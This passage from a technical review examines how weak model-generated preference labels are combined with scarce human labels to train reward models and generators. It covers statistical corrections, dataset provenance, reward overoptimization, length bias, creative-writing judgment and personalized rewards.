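5. Training continues with the new weights. At the end of the run, the reward model starts again from scratch but keeps the weights.

For a single training step, the calculation in step 3 is simple:

change in trusted loss per unit of weight = −η × (gradient of the pair's loss · gradient of the trusted loss)

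Here η is the learning rate, and the dot is a dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose Gemini labels a padded answer as better, but the trusted voters dislike padding. Training on Gemini's label would worsen the model's predictions for the trusted votes, so the pair loses weight. A pair gains weight when Gemini's label favours a concise, correct answer. Over multiple training steps, the calculation also includes each pair's effect on later steps. A version that calculated effects only one step ahead did worse.

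The pooling formula gives every weak label the same weight, so it cannot remove a systematic error. Driss and colleagues prove, for a simple regression problem, that weighting pairs individually can. In their example, half of the training labels are correct and the other half contain a small error that varies with an irrelevant feature. Neither more data nor further training on a small trusted set removes the resulting bias. But the trusted set can be used to identify a good subset of the training data, and the error of a model trained on this subset shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The proof needs as few as four trusted examples, but prose would need far more. It also assumes that only two features matter and that a program can try every subset of a given size.

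The weights are also higher for pairs on relevant topics, which may account for much of the gain. When the researchers trained on all the Arena votes without any weak labels, learned weights lowered the loss on science, mathematics and coding from 0.66 to 0.56. The trusted set in the Gemini experiment was made up of specialist prompts, which account for about 5.5% of Arena's data. At that rate, the 45,000 votes would include roughly 2,500 specialist pairs, and the full mixture would include roughly 8,500. Gemini's labels may have helped mainly by adding more pairs on relevant topics.

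Learning more than 100,000 weights from 3,000 pairs also risks overfitting. In some runs, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the loss on the trusted set. The researchers used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. They also tried a rule that calculates each weight from the texts and has only 4,609 adjustable parameters. In a test on human-labelled data, this rule did about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair, and it can weight new pairs without repeating the procedure.

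Driss and colleagues tested whether it helps to hold some scarce human labels out of training and use them to set the weights. They added about 1,700 to 6,800 science and coding pairs to 33,000 general votes. At every size, test loss was lowest when they used 250 of the specialist pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest, rather than training on all of them or using all of them to set the weights.

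Discarding pairs was riskier than weighting them. Three existing methods score each training pair by its estimated effect on the trusted set. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pairs raised the test loss to between 1.02 and 1.76, much worse than guessing. With one method, the shorter answer had won in 81% of the remaining pairs, compared with 40% in the full set, so the selection may have taught the reward model to prefer short answers.

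### Nineteen weak labels for each human one

Frankel and colleagues used about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference set whose labels they treat as human. They held back 2,000 pairs for testing and kept the original labels on 5% of the rest, or about 3,900 pairs. Other reward models labelled the remaining 74,100. They then trained a scoring layer on top of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

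The table shows held-out accuracy and the pooling formula's estimate of each mixture's value if the weak labels had only random errors.

| Weak labeller | Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Human and weak labels pooled | Value of the pool in human labels, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 33,800 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 20,000 |
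| GPT-2 Large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 9,800 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 195 |

Pooling helped with the two better labellers and hurt badly with the untrained one, as the formula predicts. In the GPT-2 row, accuracy fell by two points, although with random errors the pool should have been worth two and a half times as many human labels.

That drop could be due to chance. The test set gives each figure a margin of error of about two points either way, and the paper reports neither error bars nor repeated runs for this table. The expected gain was also small. In a related experiment using human labels alone, increasing the number of labels from about 780 to 3,900 raised accuracy by only two points, from 0.64 to 0.66. On that trend, a pool equivalent to 9,800 human labels should reach about 0.67, three points above the actual result.

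The way training mixed the labels doesn't explain the shortfall. Each training step used 16 human-labelled pairs and 128 others, so if the pooled run used the same batches, human labels had 11% of the influence rather than 5%. With that weighting, the formula gives the pool a value of 11,300, which is still a clear gain.

Systematic error is a more likely explanation. Frankel and colleagues note that the Llama labeller disagreed with the human labels mainly on verbosity and formatting, and GPT-2 probably had similar faults. Pooling did better when the team created errors by flipping labels at random. With 780 human labels and 20% of the weak labels flipped, pooling reached about 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the human labels alone.

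### Measuring the labeller's error and subtracting it

A developer can correct a systematic error without knowing its cause by having the weak labeller judge the human-labelled pairs too. The difference between its labels and the human ones on those pairs is an estimate of its error everywhere. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and its loss is

loss = H + λ × (W_new − W_human)

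H is the average loss with human labels. W_new is the average loss with weak labels on the new pairs, and W_human is the average loss with weak labels on the human-labelled pairs. The developer chooses λ, usually between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the weak labels, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction.

For example, suppose a weak labeller favours long texts and the audience does not care about length. Weak labels on the new pairs and weak labels on the human-labelled pairs each push the discriminator's score for length up by, say, 0.5, and human labels don't push it at all. With λ at 1, the total push is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because both sets of weak labels contain the same preference for length. In practice the preference cancels only on average, because the human-labelled pairs are a small sample.

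The human-labeled pairs and the new pairs must also be alike, as they are when people label a random sample from one large pool. Style infusion did not meet this condition, because only its new pairs contained news sentences. A discriminator's error on pairs of web comments is weak evidence of its error on pairs that match a comment with a news sentence, so the developer would first need human labels on some of the news pairs.

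The correction adds noise, which limits how much the weak labels can help. Let r be the correlation between the changes that a human label and a weak label on the same pair would make to the model. With the best λ and unlimited weak labels, the variance that remains is

variance = (1 − r²) × variance with human labels alone

Each human label then counts as 1/(1 − r²) labels. At the start of training, when the discriminator gives all texts similar scores, r is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. For Gemini's 68.1% agreement, r would be 0.36 and each human label would count as 1.15 labels. At 82% agreement, it would count as 1.69. The advantage shrinks as the discriminator improves, because much of the remaining variation in the human labels is disagreement between people, which the weak labeller cannot predict from the texts.

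The correction would therefore prevent the harm that pooling could do if Gemini's errors were systematic. If the errors were random, however, ideal weighting would make the mixture worth 32% more than the votes alone, while the correction would add at most 15%.

By the same rough calculation, setting λ = 1 makes training noisier than using human labels alone whenever agreement is below 75%. At 60% agreement, the variance is 1.6 times as high. The best λ is close to r, so tuning λ should give a poor labeller little influence. But the best λ has to be estimated from data, and Frankel and colleagues cite a proof that the tuned method can still do worse than human labels alone when the correlation is too weak for the sample size.

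### Accepting some bias for less noise

Frankel and colleagues argue that removing all of the bias is often a bad bargain. Their method, ABC-Align, combines three average gradients at each training step:

step = a × (human labels) + b × (weak labels on new pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (weak labels on the human-labelled pairs)

When a is 1, this is the correction described above, with b in place of λ. When a is 0 and b is 1, only the weak labels on new pairs count. When a and b add up to 1, the third term disappears, leaving an ordinary weighted pool.

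The bias in a step is (1 − a) × B, where B is the average difference between the gradients from weak and human labels. Write F for the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can reach. With plenty of weak labels, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + F)

and the expected squared error is then a × F. If B² equals F, a is 0.5 and the error is half that of the best unbiased method. If B² is nine times F, a is 0.9 and the saving is only 10%. More human labels reduce F, which raises a, so the method relies on people more as their labels accumulate. In practice the program has to estimate the bias during training, which it does by comparing two halves of each human-labelled batch.

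The next table adds ABC-Align and PP-SSL to the results from the Skywork experiment. PP-SSL is an earlier method that applies the unbiased correction and adjusts λ during training.

| Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

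The unbiased correction improved performance when the weak labels were informative and did not hurt it when they were uninformative. With the GPT-2 labeller, the correction turned a two-point loss into a four-point gain.

ABC-Align scored highest in every row, but the last row casts doubt on whether the weak labels were the reason. The untrained labeller agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align gained five points over human labels alone. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method falls back on the human labels when the weak ones are poor, but falling back would give a score of only about 0.66. The human-only run may have been weak. If it used only 16 pairs per step, its updates were noisy, and a method that makes smaller changes in response to each human label might do better whatever the weak labels are. F also depends on the number of human labels in each step, so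 larger batches might have given some of the same benefit, but the study did not test this.

The results are also hard to reconcile. ABC-Align reached 0.77 with about 780 human labels and 20% of the weak labels flipped at random. In another test, which should have been easier, it scored about 0.68 with 3,900 human labels and only 10% of the weak labels flipped. This nine-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

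The second test also compared ABC-Align with fixed mixtures. The best mixture, a weighted pool with about 20% of the weight on human labels and 80% on weak ones, scored around 0.69, slightly above ABC-Align. That weighting roughly agrees with the pooling formula, which would put 86% of the weight on the weak labels for batches of 16 and 128 pairs with 10% random errors. When errors are random, a simple weighted pool may be all a developer needs.

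The team found the same ordering when training a generator with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 5% human labels and 10% of the weak labels flipped, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.64 for human labels alone, 0.67 for pooling, 0.69 for PP-SSL and 0.72 for ABC-Align. With 30% human labels, the figures were 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75. Pooling beat human labels alone at every size, as expected when the weak labels contain few errors and none are systematic.

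### Correcting DPO for images and text

Two papers from February 2026 apply a similar correction to DPO. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators, which are further from writing, but it includes a comparison with human labels alone. The training data combined 1,250 human-labelled pairs with 3,750 pairs labelled by a Qwen vision-language model, which agreed with people about 80% of the time. The table shows PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, for two generators and two datasets.

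| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels | With 3,750 weak labels, pooled | With 3,750 weak labels, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

Pooling beat the human labels alone in three of the four cases and the correction did so in all four, but the differences are tiny. In the third row, 5,000 human labels scored no higher than 1,250, so that test could hardly show the value of extra labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, it chose the corrected version over the pooled one about three quarters of the time.

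In another experiment, Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of weak ones. With pooling, PickScore peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 weak labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, below the 21.76 for human labels alone. The corrected version stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. If 20% of the weak labels were wrong at random, adding more should have kept helping, so the decline is another sign of systematic error.

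The paper also describes the correction as a change to the labels, which makes its noise easier to see. New pairs keep their weak labels. For a human-labelled pair, the training target becomes

target = weak label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − weak label)

With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, the multiplier is 4. If the weak label matches the human label, the target doesn't change. If the human label is 1 and the weak label is 0, the target is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3. No probability can reach either of these targets, so these pairs keep pushing the model however confident it becomes. In the Skywork experiment the multiplier would be 20. A few mistakes in the human labels could then have a large effect, so it makes sense to check the pairs where the two labels disagree.

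As with ABC-Align, the corrected method sometimes gained from labels that contained almost no information. CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs. On FiFA with Stable Diffusion 1.5, pooling its labels lowered PickScore to 21.46, but the corrected version reached 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen's much better labels. With SDXL, corrected CLIP labels gave 22.57, the same score as human labels alone, which is what the theory predicts. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result suggests that part of the method's advantage may come from changes in training unrelated to label quality.

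*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the correction on text and extends it to cases where the human-labelled and weakly labelled texts come from different generators. The extension weights the human-labelled pairs in much the same way as Ackermann and colleagues weight old labels. This weighting can help when the two kinds of text overlap, but not when the new texts are unlike any that people have labelled.

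The paper's second method does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the generator's text, and this estimate is doubly robust, meaning it stays accurate if either the judge or the estimate of where the texts came from is right. Part of its error is the product of the errors in those two, so if each is off by 10%, that part is about 1%.

In their main experiment, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the trained generator's text higher than the original generator's 83.9% of the time with pooling and 93.3% with corrected DPO. Training on all the correct labels gave 96.1%.

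The experiment has no run on the correct 20% alone, so it does not show that this apparently large benefit comes from adding weak labels. Under the pooling formula, a mixture of 10,000 pairs is worth only about 1,300 correct labels, fewer than the 2,000 it contains, so human labels alone might also have beaten the pool. They might even have matched the corrected method, since with 60% agreement a full correction is noisier than using no weak labels. The errors were also random, so the experiment did not test the method on the systematic bias it is meant to remove.

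The correction has a further problem in bootstrapped augmentation, because a discriminator trained on the seed set will match most of the seed labels. Its measured error there will be close to zero even if it makes many mistakes on new pairs. Pham and colleagues note this and recommend using an outside model as the labeller. When they used the generator's own labels instead, the corrected version beat plain pooling by only 0.02 to 0.05 points. A developer could avoid the problem by training the discriminator on half of the seed set and measuring its errors on the other half, then swapping the halves so that every human label is used for both. With 2,200 pairs, each discriminator would train on only 1,100 and would probably be less accurate.

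## Do the measured gains show that people prefer the text?

Weak labels can raise a discriminator's held-out accuracy, as they did with ABC-Align, but a developer wants readers to like what the generator writes. Many studies offer more direct evidence, that another model rates the new text higher. Neither result guarantees that the intended readers prefer it. A discriminator can become more accurate on held-out pairs and still misjudge the generator's text after training, and the model used as a judge can make the same mistakes.

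| Study | What the researchers measured | What a gain means |
|---|---|---|
| Moorjani and colleagues | Overlap with human text, linguistic features | The text resembles the preferred texts |
| Driss and colleagues | Loss on Arena votes | Better prediction of people's choices |
| Frankel and colleagues | Held-out accuracy on two public sets | Better prediction of those sets' labels |
| Pace and colleagues | Held-out accuracy, a trained rater, GPT-4 | Better prediction, and other models prefer the text |
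| Tao and Li | A reward model's scores, GPT-4 | Other models prefer the text |
| Kim and colleagues | AlpacaEval | Another model prefers the text |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors' choices | People prefer the text |

Style infusion supports none of the three claims about weak labels, because its discriminator was never trained on them and its tests of the generator measured only resemblance. Ziegler and colleagues came closest to supporting the most important claim, but contractors from the same company both supplied the training labels and judged the results.

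Pace and colleagues evaluated their texts more carefully than most, using both a rater model and GPT-4 to compare texts for 1,000 prompts in random order. But the rater was trained on labels from the same project as the reward model, so if the project's workers favoured long summaries, both models could have learned to favour them too. GPT-4 was not trained on those workers' labels in this way, but it has its own biases.

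A single benchmark judged by a model can also account for most of an average gain. When Melikidze and colleagues always labelled a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's, the AlpacaEval score rose by 31.6 points and the school mathematics score by 5.5. The AlpacaEval increase made up 58% of the total gain across four benchmarks.

### Who wrote the "human" labels?

Even a gain in held-out accuracy can show agreement with a model's labels rather than with people's preferences. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that four randomly chosen models answered each instruction in the UltraFeedback dataset, and GPT-4 rated the 255,864 answers for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The original paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), reports that a reward model trained on these ratings beat other open models by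 over 6 points on average on benchmarks of human preference. GPT-4's ratings therefore predict general human preferences fairly well, but an experiment that hides most of them and treats the rest as scarce human labels still measures how well a method recovers GPT-4's ratings.

A paper's wording can hide whether its gains were measured against people or against a model. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to align a model with "human preference" from limited data, but its reference judge is GPT-4. The best method raised a small Llama model's correlation with GPT-4's scores on reasoning tasks from 0.31 to 0.63. Seraj and colleagues infer that agreement with people improved too, but the correlations they report as support are all with GPT-4.

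The Skywork set, which Frankel and colleagues used for their main comparison, has a more complicated origin. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, combined seven public datasets:

| Source | Pairs | How the preferred text was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's ratings of helpfulness |
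| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule about refusals |

The paper lists people as the annotators for the last two sources, which make up 17% of the pairs. But Liu and colleagues built the WildGuardMix pairs with a rule that a refusal beats a helpful answer if the request is harmful and loses to it if the request is harmless. So in only 9% of the pairs does the winner depend on people's ratings of the two responses, and those people scored the responses instead of choosing between them.

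Each Magpie pair consists of the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five, so it is a weak label much like those in West-of-N. Liu and colleagues noticed that the scores were biased. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, so they lowered the smaller model's scores by hand before selecting pairs. If Frankel and colleagues drew their 3,900 "human" labels at random from this mixture, about 2,800 came from ArmoRM and about 340 from human ratings.

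Hiding labels from such a set is a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover a labelling rule from a few examples and many noisy ones, but a poor test of how well it handles human judgments. People disagree with one another and change their minds, while a reward model gives the same answer every time. The weak labeller may also have been trained on data similar to that used to train the model behind the hidden labels. If both rate long answers too highly, their shared error counts as a success in the test.

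Suppose a reference model's labels match the intended readers' choices on 75% of pairs, and a method raises a discriminator's accuracy on those labels from 66% to 76%. If the discriminator's errors are unrelated to the reference model's, its accuracy on the readers' choices rises from 58% to 63%, half the reported gain. If the whole improvement falls on pairs where the reference model is wrong about the readers, its accuracy on their choices drops by ten points. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, but datasets with both human and model labels can help distinguish them. One is Preference Dissection, which has 5,240 examples from Arena with choices by people and by 32 language models.

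### When the generator finds the discriminator's mistakes

A generator trained against a discriminator searches for high-scoring text, and some text scores highly because the discriminator overrates it. Write the score as quality plus error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then on average

real gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

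If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. A discriminator trained on less data has larger errors, so a smaller share is real. Quality still rises with the score in this simple case, but in practice it can fall once the generator's text no longer resembles the seed set.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized text against those, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n texts. For the second method, the true score followed a simple curve:

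true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting generator, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve was fitted to picks from up to 1,000 texts, and it also predicted the results for picks from up to 60,000.

More comparisons gave higher true scores and less decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help. This suggests that a seed set can be too small for a reward model to guide a generator, however long the training. However, 2,000 is not a general minimum, since Moorjani's discriminator reached 80% accuracy with about 2,200 quotation pairs.

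In the same experiments, the usual protection, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, did not raise the true score at any given distance. It only stopped the generator sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that fresh labels would help. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted true score rises by β × d × log k, assuming that α and β stay constant from round to round.

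*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M:

real gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence from the starting generator, σ is the spread of quality among its answers, and p is the share of possible texts that are relevant to a given prompt. The theory assumes that nothing can be learned from the comparisons about texts they don't include, so p also stands in for how well preferences generalize. With M = 2,000 comparisons and p at 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 3.7, which equals the divergence produced by picking the best of about 110 texts. Moving the generator beyond that divergence cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about 27%.

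To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score that smaller reward models achieved. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Unlike most seed sets, the data had 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. As in the 2022 study, no people took part, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

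### Length in place of quality

Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized generators write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. One possible cause is that the training data contain no overly long answers. Another is that length accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but a generator can add words without adding information.

Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the second problem, because the test pairs contain the same link between length and quality. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on Anthropic's human-labelled pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten stayed below 0.74 when they used the text alone. Adding four explicit features (length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84.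 The higher score could mean that the models learned something real about when people want a long answer, or that they found a better shortcut.

A stronger test is to balance length before training. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as preferred. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. The researchers removed pairs until the preferred story was the longer one half the time at each size of length difference. They then compared small reward models on a balanced test. A model trained on 1.03 million unbalanced pairs levelled off at 70% accuracy and strongly favoured longer stories, while training on the balanced set of 43,827 pairs gave higher accuracy with about 4% as much data. A developer with a small seed set can't easily spare pairs from it,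 but weak labels are so plentiful that removing some to balance length does little harm.

### Can reward models judge creative writing?

LitBench also tests how well models predict taste in fiction. In each of its 2,480 test pairs, both stories have at least ten upvotes and the winner has a clear lead. The winner was also posted later, so extra time online can't explain its lead. The best reward model trained on LitBench's own pairs reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model at the time, reached 73% without such training, and small open models scored 56–60%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a newer model that compares two texts and writes a critique, against the same 73% for Claude.

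The more revealing test used new stories and new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Crowdworkers from the United States and Britain, 10 to 13 for each pair, chose the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. By the bell-curve calculation for West-of-N, a reward model with 78% accuracy should almost always identify the better story in such an extreme pair, so the majority should have been much larger. Claude's judgments of these stories were no better than chance, although it had done well on the Reddit pairs.

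Part of the drop may come from the change in readers, because Reddit users are more likely than the general public to be male and educated, and people also upvote for social reasons. The stories also changed, from ones written by amateurs to ones written by a language model. This second change occurs whenever a developer trains a generator against a reward model.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tried to isolate taste more strictly. The researchers collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts in eight genres, removed texts with factual or grammatical errors, and excluded pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators rated the texts from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

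| Type of model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models that output only a score | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | 57%, 63%, 82% | 50%, 63%, 73% |
| Fourteen general language models as judges | 46–69% | 42–63% |

The 81.8% accuracy that the paper's summary gives for reward models that reason first comes from one model in English. Across both languages, models of this type average about 65%. In LitBench, by contrast, adding reasoning lowered a reward model's accuracy to 72%. It is therefore too early to conclude that a style discriminator needs written reasoning.

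The summary also describes score-only reward models as near chance, with an average of 52.7%, but one of the four was built for mathematics, and another reached 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what chance would explain. Two of the four have almost identical English results across the eight genres, which may be a copying error. The large swings between genres are also weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so a swing from 18% to 82% is probably the difference between two and nine correct answers out of 11.

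Length may not be fully controlled either. The standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected ones, which could not happen if the two texts in each pair were nearly the same length. Despite these problems, the benchmark supports the modest conclusion that good results on general preference data are little evidence of literary judgement. A small Llama reward model trained on the Skywork pairs, about 1% of which are creative writing, scored 53% in English.

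These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but researchers still rely on the same human judgements. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs from *Beyond Correctness*. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests on LitBench, with each pair shown in both orders, and on 1,959 writing comparisons from Arena.

### One reader's taste and the majority's

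When a benchmark pools many readers' choices, a discriminator can get the best score by always predicting the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of an audience always prefers ornate prose and 30% always prefers plain prose. A discriminator trained on everyone's choices will give ornate text a 70% chance of winning, and so always rank it first. Its accuracy will be 70%, the highest possible without information about who is judging, but it will be wrong every time for the minority. In the pooled data, this split in preferences looks the same as random disagreement.

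Self-labelling makes this worse. With 2,000 human pairs, the minority supplies 600 votes for plain prose. If the discriminator then labels 20,000 new pairs, it will mark the ornate text as preferred in every pair, and the share of labels favouring plain prose will fall from 30% to under 3%. Pooled held-out accuracy would not reveal this dilution of a real preference.

*PerSPL* learns a separate reward for each user and also gives weak labels to single texts from a shared pool. The same text can get different labels for different users. This requires scores that are comparable between prompts. If two texts for one prompt score 101 and 100, and two for another score 1 and 0, both pairs are in the right order, but any single threshold will misclassify at least one text. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each human-labelled pair towards zero, which would turn both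 pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. It then labels the shared texts and keeps only the confident labels.

The researchers compared this with training on the users' labels alone. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices for users whose labels were used in the main training.

| Training | HelpSteer2, two settings | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' labels only | 70.9%, 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
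| Weak labels added, scores not centred | 66.5%, 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Weak labels added, scores centred | 71.6%, 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Without centring, the weak labels made results worse in every setting, by up to 6.5 points. With centring, they improved results by less than 2 points. In a test with simulated users, the gain also depended on the source of the unlabelled text. It was 3.2 points when the texts came from the same generators as the labelled pairs and 0.7 points when they all came from different ones.

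The HelpSteer2 users are also simulated, by weighting people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity differently. The Reddit users are real, and so are the 38 people from Arena, who each have 12 or 25 labelled pairs. On Arena, PerSPL reached 83.0% for users in the main training and 81.0% for new users, compared with 80.3% and 76.9% for the underlying reward model without personal adjustment. Each person had about 15 test comparisons.

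PerSPL can work with so few labels only because it starts from a *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward model, which already predicts general preferences well. It adjusts how a few learned components of taste combine for each user, so it may struggle with a preference that none of them captures. The study did not train a generator on the personal rewards, so it supports only the first of the three claims.

### A test with the intended readers

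The missing experiment is simple. A developer would train one generator on the seed set alone and another on the seed set plus weak labels, with the same amount of training and tuning for both. Readers from the target audience who supplied none of the training labels would then choose between the two generators' texts for new prompts, without knowing which generator wrote which text and with the order randomized.

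If readers truly prefer the second generator 55% of the time, about 780 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. They would cost about $235 at the roughly 30 cents per comparison that AlpacaFarm paid. If the true rate is 60%, about 200 choices are enough. Choices by the same reader or about the same prompt are not fully independent, so it is better to use many readers and prompts than to collect many answers from a few. Training each generator several times with different random seeds would also show how much of the difference is due to chance.

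The effect of length needs to be checked separately. Suppose that the second generator wins 60% of comparisons and that its text is longer in 80% of them, where it wins 65% of the time, compared with only 40% in the rest. Weighting the two groups equally lowers its win rate to 52.5%, so most of its advantage disappears. Readers may want longer text, in which case the 60% is the relevant figure. But a developer could then get much of the same benefit by asking the first generator to write more.

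Training a third generator on the same additional texts, but with half the labels swapped at random, would show whether a gain came from the discriminator's labels or just from the extra text.
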